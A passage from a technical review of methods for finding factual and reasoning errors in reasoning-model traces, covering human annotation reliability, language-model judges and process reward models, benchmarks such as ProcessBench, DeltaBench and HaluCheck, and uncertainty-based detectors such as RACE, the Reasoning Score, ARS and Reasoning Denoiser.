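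Another approach is to have people label a few traces and a language model label the rest. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), eight people labelled harmful behaviour in 691 sentences from 13 traces, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled 56,931 sentences for $22.38. The researchers supported the machine labels by showing that each category was about as common in them as in the human sample. Similar frequencies don't show that individual labels are right, because false alarms and missed cases can cancel out.

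Annotators also get tired. In an early phase of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues found that annotators were spending much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions, and redesigned the task. Mixing in test questions throughout a session can show whether accuracy falls towards the end.

Showing annotators a model's suggested label saves time, but they may accept it without checking. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of failed runs by AI agents, reports how often the annotators' majority choice of the critical error matched the model's suggestion. A high match rate could mean that the model was right or that the annotators followed it. Having some annotators work without suggestions would distinguish these explanations. The annotators agreed less on the set with longer runs and more code, where Fleiss' kappa was 0.67, compared with 0.91 on the other set. The code may have mattered more than the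 length.

Long traces contain a lot of repetition, and annotators don't always recognise it. In *ARBOR* (2026), researchers showed an annotator 45 steps that restated earlier content, along with the earlier versions. The annotator labelled only 21 as repetition, including 16 of the 25 that restated the model's own results and 5 of the 20 that restated facts given in the puzzle. If an error rate counts each distinct claim once, annotators need to know whether restating the question counts as repetition.

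Labelling whole traces is quicker but may not be reliable. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators classified whole traces by reasoning style, and a revised scheme raised κ for the reasoning models from 0.29 to only 0.48, though judging style is more subjective than spotting errors. In *GRACE*, by contrast, annotators labelled 2,044 steps as faithful to a supplied document or not and reached a κ of 0.82, even though the researchers had chosen traces on which model judges disagreed.

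Discarding disputed items makes the sample easier than ordinary output. The two reviewers of the surgery sentences in *FindTheFlaws* agreed that 598 were flawed and 1,306 were sound, and disagreed on 479. Leaving out the disputed sentences gives an error rate of 31%. The rate for all the sentences could be from 25% to 45%, depending on how many of the disputed ones were flawed.

Checkers can also look better on such samples. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of whether models use their written reasoning, a model judge matched a human on 91% of a pilot sample from one set of difficult tasks. That figure was based on 23 easy cases, and agreement was lower in a larger study with two annotators.

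Discarding every trace that contains a disputed step removes mostly long traces, as it does with unverifiable claims. About 6% of the steps in REVEAL had too little agreement between annotators. At that rate, if disputes were independent, only about 0.2% of 100-step traces would remain. It is therefore better to keep the trace and report the disputed steps separately.

For long traces, labelling a random selection of steps from many traces is usually better than labelling every step of a few. Annotators still need the question and enough earlier text to understand each step. If errors are rare, annotators spend most of their time confirming correct steps, so researchers sometimes check only the steps that an automatic checker has flagged. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports a manual check in which 80.4% of the errors flagged in long traces were clearly or somewhat real. Checking only flagged steps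 takes less labelling and gives an estimate of precision, but measuring sensitivity also requires labelling some of the steps the checker did not flag.

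## Using language models to judge each step

Labelling long traces by hand is slow and expensive. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, put the cost of human labels at about $15 per trace. For *Filtered Reasoning Score*, a language model graded 13,500 traces for about $12, or less than a tenth of a cent each. The model's grades were much less detailed than the human labels, but at that price a researcher can check every trace instead of a sample.

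### Critics and process reward models

A critic is a general language model prompted to find errors in another model's reasoning. It receives the question and the trace, usually with numbered steps, and can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so a person can check the explanation. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, critiqued the earlier solution about cos 568°. It tested the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) with θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified the step containing the error.

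A process reward model reads the question and the solution and returns a number for every step, usually without an explanation. The user sets a threshold, and the first step that scores below it is the predicted error.

The meaning of a process reward model's score depends on its training labels. Some models learn from human labels, such as those in PRM800K, while others, such as Math-Shepherd, learn from estimates of each step's usefulness rather than its truth.

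The two kinds of judge have started to merge. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025; not the group that built CheckRLM) describe newer process reward models that write a critique of each step before scoring it. Their model critiques each step of its own reasoning as it writes.

### Setting up a judge

A judge can read the whole trace at once or one step at a time. Reading it all at once lets the judge detect a later retraction, but it may lose track of a long trace. Judging steps separately gives each step its own verdict, which helped the older verifiers tested on REVEAL. It also takes more computation. If each prompt includes all the earlier steps, the judge reads about 125 times as much text for a 250-step trace as it would reading the trace once.

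Some judges see the correct answer, as in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, while others, such as the critics in *ProcessBench*, get only the problem and the solution. A judge that sees the correct answer can tell that something went wrong when the trace's final answer differs, but this doesn't help it check claims that the answer doesn't depend on. For example, it can't infer from Marie Curie's age of 44 that she received the 1911 prize alone. As with human annotators, seeing the correct answer might also make the judge more lenient towards traces that reach it.

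Like a human annotator, the judge can stop at the first error or look for all of them.

Researchers can also take several judgements and use the majority. If a judge is right about a step 80% of the time and its mistakes are random, the majority of three judgements will be right about 90% of the time. Voting helps much less with systematic mistakes. For example, if a judge has wrongly learned that Curie shared the 1911 prize with Pierre, it will probably repeat that error in every judgement.

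The last choice is between a yes-or-no label and a mark on a scale. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, GPT-4o-mini marks each trace from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The overall score is the average of the four marks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A trace with a 2 for factuality and 5, 5 and 4 for the rest gets 0.75, the same as a trace with a 4 for everything, so the overall score can hide a serious factual problem.

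Three of the four marks were closely correlated with one another (0.90 to 0.98), but the factuality mark correlated much less with them (0.35 to 0.61), so it is better to look at it separately when studying factual errors. However, a factuality mark of 2 doesn't show which claims are false or how many.

To test the judge, ten people scored 500 samples without seeing its scores. The judge came within one point of them 78% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a five-point scale, since a judge that gave every trace a 3 would be within one point of every score from 2 to 4. The correlation of 0.73 between human and machine scores is better evidence. The rubric and a process reward model can't simply replace each other, because their scores had almost no correlation across all the traces (0.15), although this rose to 0.78 among the traces that the reasoning models had written most confidently.

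### ProcessBench: finding the first error in a short solution

*ProcessBench* became a standard test for both kinds of judge. Zheng and colleagues built it from 3,400 solutions to problems in four existing datasets: 400 from GSM8K (grade school) and 1,000 each from MATH (competition), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad). Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, and half of the solutions in each set have the correct final answer. Another model divided the solutions into steps of similar size because their line breaks were too inconsistent. Solutions have five to nine steps on average.

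The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and, unlike the judges being tested, saw the reference solutions. Three annotators looked at each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%.

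The judge has to name the earliest wrong step or say that there is none. Its score is the F1 described earlier, which combines its accuracy on faulty solutions with its accuracy on correct ones. On GSM8K, GPT-4o named the right step in 70.0% of the faulty solutions and passed 91.2% of the correct ones:

F1 = 2 × 70.0 × 91.2 / (70.0 + 91.2) = 79.2

The F1 formula gives low scores to judges that nearly always give the same verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted every correct GSM8K solution but located the error in only 15.5% of the faulty ones. The ordinary average of these two accuracies is 58, but its F1 is 27. Accuracy on faulty solutions is also stricter than sensitivity, because a judge that rejects a faulty solution but names the wrong step gets no credit.

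Some of the results from December 2024 were:

| Judge | Kind | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Critic, one judgement | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic, vote of eight | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic, one judgement | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Critic, vote of eight | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model, human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
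| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Critic, vote of eight | 36.5 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | Process reward model, utility labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that existing process reward models were generally worse than the best critics, especially on hard problems. They blame training labels based on how useful a step is for reaching the right answer, because solutions to hard problems often get there despite a faulty step. But the best critics were also much larger. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, no critic scored above 32.6, while Zheng and colleagues' own process reward model, trained on PRM800K's human labels, scored 56.5. The source of the labels seems to have mattered at least as much as the kind of judge.

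Voting also affected the ranking. QwQ scored higher than GPT-4o in the table, but QwQ's score came from a vote over eight judgements and GPT-4o's from a single one. With a single judgement, QwQ's average fell from 71.5 to 49.1, well below GPT-4o's 61.9. Zheng and colleagues used greedy decoding for the single judgements, meaning that the model always picked the most likely next word, and this may explain part of the drop. Qwen2.5-72B lost only about three points.

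On the hard problems, false alarms were common. GPT-4o found fault with 34% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 8% for o1-mini.

This ranking is too old to guide the choice of a judge in October 2026. In 2024, o1-mini already scored within seven points of the maximum on GSM8K, so that part can't separate stronger models by much. Omni-MATH left more room for improvement, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, particularly on the olympiad problems. As judges improve, a larger share of their apparent mistakes could be cases where the label is wrong.

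### DeltaBench: finding every error in a long trace

ProcessBench solutions are short and tidy, unlike the traces of reasoning models. DeltaBench (He et al., February 2025) uses 1,236 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 concern mathematics, 373 programming, 154 the natural sciences and 147 general reasoning. They average about 4,400 tokens, and the longest has more than 13,000.

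Labelling every paragraph of such a trace would be tedious, so GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs into sections, each covering one subtask, such as working out a case or checking a result. A trace has 16 sections on average. For each section, annotators with master's degrees or doctorates recorded:

- whether it tries a new strategy;
- whether it helps to reach the right answer;
- whether it contains an error and, if so, the step where the error first appears, an explanation and a correction;
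- whether the model reflects on its earlier work, and whether that reflection is correct.

Before annotation, DeltaBench used automatic checks of final answers to select traces likely to contain errors. It therefore measures how well a judge locates errors, not how often the judge would report an error in a sound trace.

A critic reads the whole trace and lists all the faulty sections. Suppose sections 4 and 9 contain errors and the critic lists 4, 7 and 12. Its precision is 1 in 3, its recall is 1 in 2 and its F1 is 0.40. He and colleagues calculate F1 for each trace and then take the average. They call this macro-F1, a name that REVEAL uses for a different calculation. In percentages, the main results were:

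| Judge | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| o1-mini | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |

The best critic's performance was close to that in the invented example. The ranking is almost the reverse of the one on *ProcessBench*, where o1-mini was far ahead of GPT-4o. Some of the reasoning models' failures had little to do with spotting errors. According to He and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview sometimes didn't follow the instructions, and o1-preview tended to assume that a trace was correct without examining it properly. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often answered the question instead of judging the trace. A different prompt or a newer model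 might avoid these problems, so the low scores from early 2025 don't show that reasoning models make poor critics.

Scoring was also stricter than on *ProcessBench*. GPT-4 Turbo correctly identified the first error in 57.0% of traces and at least one error in 69.2%, both much higher than its F1 for finding all errors.

Critics did noticeably worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on shorter ones. Process reward models were steadier because they score sections in order instead of reading the whole trace at once. Most judges were best at detecting calculation errors and worst at detecting poor choices of strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy. A poor strategy isn't a factual error, so the overall scores measure more than the detection of factual errors.

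The process reward models' results depend heavily on the threshold for counting a section as faulty. He et al. set it at one standard deviation below the dataset's average score. When they instead counted the lowest 5% of scores as errors, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's F1 rose from 29.2 to 46.5, higher than any critic's. They consider the second figure too generous because that threshold fixes the proportion of scores counted as errors in advance. But the original threshold also depends on the distribution of scores on the test data, and there is no obvious reason to treat it as the correct one. The claim that critics beat process reward models on long traces is therefore weak.

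A process reward model can also rank sections for a person to read, which needs no threshold. He et al. took the k lowest-scoring sections and divided the number of faulty ones by k or by the total number of faulty sections, whichever was smaller. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 49% with k = 1 and 83% with k = 5. In a trace with 16 sections and no more than five errors, choosing five sections at random would find about 31% of the errors. Ranking can therefore save a reader much work even when the model's verdicts are too unreliable for counting errors.

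He et al. also tested whether models can judge their own traces. QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking all did worse on their own traces than on those of other models, and DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower. A model might repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error when it judges its own trace. DeepSeek-R1's gap may also be partly because its traces are harder for any judge, since only 3.1% of its errors were calculation errors, the type that judges catch most easily. Comparing several judges on the same DeepSeek-R1 traces would separate the two explanations.

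### Why a good mathematics judge may miss invented facts

A judge can check a calculation by redoing it, since the numbers are usually in the question or the trace. But it can't work out from the question whether Curie wrote to her sister on the morning of the 1911 ceremony. Without search or documents, it can only compare such a claim with what it learned in training. If the judge and the reasoning model learned the same mistake from the same web pages, the judge will approve it.

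In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on this kind of check. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, uses general text rather than reasoning models' traces. Language models altered Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions by attaching a fact to the wrong person or thing, changing a number or adding an invented detail. Because the researchers had the original text, they knew exactly where each error was.

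The models under test could call a text hallucinated, not hallucinated or uncertain. "Uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always chose it would score 50%. The table shows some of the English results, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Model | Score | Answered "uncertain" | Right when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 82% |
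| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.3% | 54% |

GPT-5 mini scored low mostly because it often abstained. When it did give a verdict, it was right more often than GPT-5.4, although it was probably judging easier texts. Its score would have been very different if the researchers had required a verdict on every text.

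Locating the error was harder than detecting it. On a measure of identifying the altered passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73 and GPT-5.4 scored 43. A judge that correctly detects an error in a trace may therefore still flag the wrong claim, which matters when counting errors per claim.

Another part of the benchmark describes people, places and things that don't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" on 93% of the English descriptions and GPT-5 mini on 7%, and both flagged the rest. Because every description is invented, a model that is suspicious of everything can flag as many as one that knows the subjects don't exist. Qwen3-8B flagged about 95% of the invented descriptions but was barely better than chance on the altered texts about real things.

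A researcher who uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and counts "uncertain" claims as correct would miss nearly all of the invented claims. It is better to report uncertain claims separately, as with claims for which a web check finds no evidence.

Qiu and colleagues then ran five Qwen3 models with and without thinking. On the altered texts, thinking helped the models find and correct errors. For example, one passage connected Samsung's TV service with the webOS operating system. With thinking, the model correctly identified webOS as LG's system and Tizen as Samsung's. Thinking worked here because it let the model retrieve a fact it had already stored. On the invented subjects, thinking made the models more likely to give a firm verdict.

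Giving the models web search results helped them detect, locate and correct errors, generally more than thinking alone did, so search is worth adding to a judge of factual claims. The weaker models gained the most, but some still did worse with search than the best models did without it. The search results could be incomplete or irrelevant, and the weaker models were less able to recognize this.

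HaluCheck also contains records of AI agents at work, which are closer to reasoning traces because they include reasoning, tool calls and the results of those calls. The planted errors include unsupported premises and misread results, so the judge has to check the text against its context rather than rely on memory. GPT-5.4 had the best English score, 72.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.3% and GPT-5 mini scored 70.7%, although they were almost 20 points apart on the altered texts. A judge's skill with facts from memory therefore poorly predicts how well it follows a long record, and researchers should test both on material like the traces they are studying.

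### When one judge's labels test another

Human labels for long traces are scarce, so researchers sometimes treat a strong model's labels as correct when they test other judges. Xu and colleagues did this for *Stepwise Think-Critique*, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model critiques its own mathematical reasoning. GPT-5-mini labelled every step in 1,200 of that model's traces, 240 from each of five problem sets. The traces on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had about 250 steps each, so that set alone had more than 60,000 labels.

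GPT-5-mini agreed with the known final answers about 90% of the time, but that doesn't test its labels on the steps in between. As a second check, Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, relabeled the AIME steps. The two models agreed on 88.1% of the steps, but GPT-5-mini labeled 19.2% of them as wrong and Claude only 10.1%, so the measured error rate is nearly twice as high with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

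The published figures allow a closer look. For every 1,000 steps, the two judges' labels would be roughly:

| | Claude: wrong | Claude: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini: wrong | 87 | 105 | 192 |
| GPT-5-mini: right | 14 | 794 | 808 |
| Total | 101 | 899 | 1,000 |

Claude rejected more than half of the errors that GPT-5-mini flagged. Cohen's kappa between the two models is about 0.53, similar to the agreement between the human experts on law and medicine in *FindTheFlaws*. By these figures, GPT-5-mini misses about one in seven of the errors that Claude flags, although Xu and colleagues write that it almost never misses one. Without human labels for the steps, there is no way to tell which model is right when they disagree.

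The labels may still be good enough for comparing judges. When Xu and colleagues scored their model against Claude's labels instead of GPT-5-mini's, its F1 on AIME rose only from 71.0 to 71.4. They calculate F1 as in *ProcessBench*, but for single steps instead of whole solutions.

Their comparison with other judges is less reliable. Measured against GPT-5-mini's labels, their model had an average F1 of 67.4, and the best of seven process reward models had 65.9, even with the most favourable threshold chosen for each process reward model on each set of problems. But they had first trained their model on example critiques by GPT-5, a close relative of GPT-5-mini. Their model may therefore make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini, which would raise its score and could easily account for the 1.5-point lead. They report the check against Claude's labels only for their own model, so it doesn't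 settle the comparison.

When one judge's labels are the reference for testing another, the second judge scores better if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose 100 steps are faulty and the reference judge misses 40 of them. A second judge that catches only the other 60 appears to have a sensitivity of 100%, although its true sensitivity is 60%. If it also caught 20 of the 40 that the reference judge missed, those 20 correct flags would count as false alarms.

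Using a judge from another developer as the reference reduces this risk, but two models trained on similar text can still make the same factual errors. Planted errors avoid this problem because the evaluator knows where they are, though they may be easier or harder to spot than natural errors. For natural errors, the reference needs at least some labels from people who have checked the sources or redone the work, including labels on steps that every model approved.

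## Detectors that score a whole trace from repeated samples or internal states

The detectors in this section use signs of model uncertainty to estimate how likely a trace is to be wrong, without judging its content as model judges do. These signs include inconsistencies between repeated samples, low probabilities for the tokens the model generated, and unusual patterns in its hidden states (the vectors of internal activations it computes for each token). Some other detectors use hidden states to locate the faulty step, but these give the whole trace a single score.

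Detectors that compare repeated samples rely on the fact that a model tends to answer more consistently when it has learned a fact than when it hasn't. If a model dates Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize to 1911 in all ten samples, it probably learned the date, whereas if it gives four different years, at most one of them is right. But a model that has firmly learned a false date will also repeat it, so these detectors can easily miss such mistakes.

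### What counts as an error in the tests

Most researchers test these detectors on how well they predict whether the final answer is right, even when the detector uses the trace. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to compare each answer with the reference answer, and counts the rollout as a hallucination if the answer is wrong. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) use the same kind of label for detectors that also use the trace. Under this rule, the trace that puts Everest in Arizona and still reaches the right answer counts as truthful, and a detector loses points for flagging it.

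*Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception. Its test set, ReTruthQA, labels traces as hallucinated or truthful. However, the paper describes a reasoning hallucination as a coherent but factually incorrect trace that leads to a faulty conclusion, which excludes factually incorrect traces that reach the right answer.

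Gekhman and colleagues' figures show that a detector's AUROC can depend heavily on whether the label is a wrong answer or a false fact in the trace. A detector that flagged every wrong answer and no right ones would have a perfect AUROC of 100 for finding wrong answers (as a percentage, where 50 is chance). On EntityQuestions, 67.8% of the traces with a false fact had a wrong answer, and 71.1% of the traces without one had a right answer. The same detector would therefore have a sensitivity of 67.8%, a specificity of 71.1% and an AUROC of only about 69.5 for finding traces with false facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, its AUROC for finding them would be 57.5.

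### How reasoning affects older detectors

Researchers designed the first detectors of this kind for models that answered without a long trace. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated words were, according to the model's own probabilities. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. SelfCheckGPT checks whether other samples contradict the main answer. Verbalized certainty is the confidence the model states when asked how sure it is.

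Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested how well such detectors work when the model reasons before answering. They began with multiple-choice questions, where the probability of the chosen option can serve as a detector. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, step-by-step prompting raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 54.6% to 77.4%, but the AUROC of its answer probabilities fell from 71.8 to 64.2. The model had become more confident in general, including when it was wrong.

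Part of this fall could come from a change in which answers are wrong. If reasoning fixes the model's low-confidence mistakes, most of those left will be high-confidence ones, which are harder to detect. Comparing only questions that the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning would help separate this effect from any direct effect of reasoning on detection.

The main experiment covered eight detectors, four models, four datasets, three ways of prompting for reasoning and two ways of marking answers. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. If reasoning made no difference, about half would fall by chance, so the effect is real but far from universal. Each detector had 96 combinations, and Cheng and colleagues' counts for seven of them add up as follows:

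| Detector | What it uses | Combinations in which AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | Other samples, compared by prompting a model | 68 |
| In-Context Sharpness | Internal activations | 68 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 64 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Contradictions between samples | 56 |
| Hidden Score | Hidden states | 53 |
| EigenScore | Hidden states of several samples | 48 |
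| Attention Score | Attention between tokens | 41 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that detectors that compare samples are affected least and that those relying on the model's self-assessment are affected most. The counts only partly support this. Attention Score, which uses a single rollout, got worse least often. The seven counts total 398, which would leave 42 falls for verbalized certainty, one of the methods they describe as most affected. Counting falls also gives a one-point loss the same weight as a twenty-point loss.

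One of their examples shows how reasoning can mislead a detector. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model prompted to reason added that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia. Its answer was wrong, but its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling was more informative, because the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another.

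### RACE: comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

Comparing only answers can miss disagreement between the traces. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model has to name the city where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four rollouts give the same wrong answer, New York, but one reaches it through Smith Barney, another through Ogilvy and a third through a firm called "Smith & Nance".

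Their detector, RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), works as follows:

1. The model produces one main rollout, always choosing the most likely next token, and five random samples.
2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model shortens each trace to the steps needed to reach its answer.
3. RACE calculates four signals, each of which is higher when an error is more likely.
4. It adds the four signals to get the final score.

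The first signal is disagreement in the reasoning. A classifier estimates the probability that each sample's shortened trace contradicts each step of the main trace. RACE averages these probabilities over the samples for each step, then takes a weighted average over the steps, giving more weight to steps that receive more attention from the answer. If two steps have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and average probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the signal is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31.

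The second signal is the spread of the sampled answers, which RACE measures with SINdex, a refined version of semantic entropy. For the third, RACE tests whether the main reasoning fits the answers by giving the shortened main trace to a language model and measuring how uncertain that model is about each word of the sampled answers. The fourth, internal coherence, is the share of people, places and other named things in the original trace that are missing from the shortened one. If the original has eight and the shortened one keeps five, the signal is 3/8.

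The first three signals are rough stand-ins for the terms of an identity from information theory:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q).

Here Q is the question, R the reasoning and A the answer. H measures uncertainty, and I measures how strongly the reasoning and the answer depend on each other. The fourth signal was added for reasoning models. RACE gives all four signals equal weight, but the two based on entropy can exceed 1 and the others can't, so their influence may not be equal.

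Wang and colleagues tested RACE on seven reasoning models and four sets of factual questions. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven models:

| Question set | Comparing full traces | Comparing answers (SINdex) | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.5 | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| TriviaQA | 61.5 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| NQ-Open | 60.3 | 70.3 | 75.6 |
| SQuAD | 55.4 | 76.9 | 79.6 |

RACE beat every baseline in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. Its lead over SINdex was consistent but small, about three to five points, so most of what it detects can be detected from the answers alone. Comparing the full traces directly worked much worse, which suggests the shortening step matters a great deal.

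The shortening step also makes it hard to tell how much RACE gains from the reasoning. The model that shortens the traces is given the answer and keeps the steps that lead to it. If one rollout's answer is New York and another's is Washington, their shortened traces will probably contradict each other simply because the answers differ. On HotpotQA, disagreement between shortened traces by itself scored between 75.0 and 79.8 across five models, close to the 74.2 to 78.2 for disagreement between answers.

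A worse drawback of shortening the trace is that it can remove factual errors before they are detected. The Curie trace falsely claims that she shared the 1911 prize with Pierre, but a good summary would omit this because it plays no part in calculating her age. The coherence signal might register the missing name, but it would do the same for a true aside. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that RACE detects hallucinations "even when the final answer appears correct". That may be true for wrong answers that look convincing, but their tests can't show it for correct answers, because those count as free of hallucination whatever the trace contains.

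RACE is fairly quick to run. In a test on 100 questions, generating the samples and calculating the score took 49% longer than generating a single response, and sampling took up most of the extra time. RACE needs only text from the model under test, but the text must include the trace.

### The Reasoning Score

*Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 conference paper by Sun and colleagues, uses the model's internal states instead of comparing samples. A language model processes text through a series of layers, then converts the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would have predicted at that point.

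The Reasoning Score measures how much these predictions change across the late layers. For a reasoning step c, it is

R(c) = average over the tokens in c and the chosen late layers j of JSD(q_N, q_j),

where q_N is the final layer's prediction and q_j is layer j's. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two distributions P and Q. With M as their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

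where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier test of cited evidence.

Suppose the final layer gives "44" a probability of 0.9 and "43" a probability of 0.1. The divergence is about 0.10 if a late layer still gives them 0.5 each, and about 0.0005 if it already gives them 0.88 and 0.12.

The score measures late changes in the model's prediction. Sun and colleagues interpret a high score as deep reasoning and a low one as shallow pattern-matching, on the theory that late layers do most of the reasoning. To test this, they added irrelevant remarks to grade-school mathematics problems and had GPT-4o identify the steps that the remarks had misled. Those steps scored significantly lower. This fits their interpretation, but the misled steps may also have scored low because they repeated words from the question, which could be easy to predict early.

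In faulty traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they found three patterns:

- The score fluctuates more in the early steps. They measure this as the standard deviation divided by the mean.
- Later steps pay more attention to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores, which Sun and colleagues associate with shallow reasoning or overthinking.
- In steps that they classify as overthinking, a higher score goes with higher perplexity. Normally a higher score goes with lower perplexity.

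The second pattern includes cases where the model went from a correct step back to a bad one. When the score suddenly rose very high, the step before the jump was often correct and the step after it introduced an error.

The detector, Reasoning Hallucination Detection (RHD), is a weighted sum of the average score and measures of these three patterns. For traces from the same 7-billion-parameter model, its AUROC on ReTruthQA was 79.8 for mathematics, 65.3 for science and 73.6 for questions that combine several facts. GPT-4o, prompted as a critic, scored lower on mathematics (75.1) and multi-fact questions (71.2) but higher on science (70.5). RHD requires the model's internal activations, which limits it to open-weight models, while GPT-4o needs only the text.

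### When the trace makes detection worse

A detector can do worse when it is given the trace as well as the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on Qwen3-8B's hidden states for the same answers with and without the trace, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Including the trace gave mixed results across the model's layers and sometimes lowered the AUROC. They suggest that the wording and style of a trace can vary widely without changing the answer, and that a detector may learn those differences instead of signs that the answer is wrong.

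Answer-agreement representation shaping (ARS) uses the trace only as context. It takes the hidden state at the last token of the trace, just before the answer begins, and adds a little random noise. The model then writes an answer from the altered state. After six attempts, the same model judges which answers agree with the original. If five are still 44 and one is 43, the answer's estimated stability is 5/6.

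ARS uses these comparisons to train a small linear layer that transforms the hidden states of answers so that agreeing answers move closer together and disagreeing ones move further apart. This training needs no correctness labels. At test time, ARS transforms the hidden state of one ordinary answer and passes it to an existing detector, without adding noise or sampling again.

Fang and colleagues try to clean up the trace. They annotated steps in Qwen3-8B's traces on AIME 2024 and found that irrelevant and repetitive steps made detection worse. The last token of the final answer gave these steps less attention than informative ones, averaging 0.0021 for irrelevant steps, 0.0033 for repetitive steps and 0.0065 for informative steps.

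Reasoning Denoiser treats the steps that receive the most attention as informative and those that receive the least as noise. It uses these labels to train a small network to place the informative steps close together and scatter the rest. At test time, it removes the steps that lie far from the others and gives the remaining trace to any detector.

Both methods improved existing detectors on Qwen3-8B's answers to TruthfulQA:

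| Method | Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | Contrast-consistent search, which learns without labels | 66.9 | 86.6 |
| ARS | Classifier trained on labelled answers | 78.7 | 83.7 |
| Reasoning Denoiser | Contrast-consistent search | 68.6 | 87.3 |
| Reasoning Denoiser | Classifier trained on labelled answers | 80.4 | 86.4 |
| Reasoning Denoiser | Perplexity | 58.2 | 63.5 |
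| Reasoning Denoiser | Stated certainty | 50.4 | 61.1 |

The best results came from removing 70% of the steps. Removing steps at random worsened all four detectors that Fang and colleagues tested, so the improvement doesn't come just from shortening the trace.

That figure is a warning for anyone who wants to find false statements. A false aside that the answer doesn't depend on probably receives little attention, as does a claim that the trace later corrects, so Reasoning Denoiser would tend to delete both. ARS also misses errors that don't affect the answer, because they don't make it less stable. Both methods get better at predicting wrong answers by ignoring material that an error count should include.

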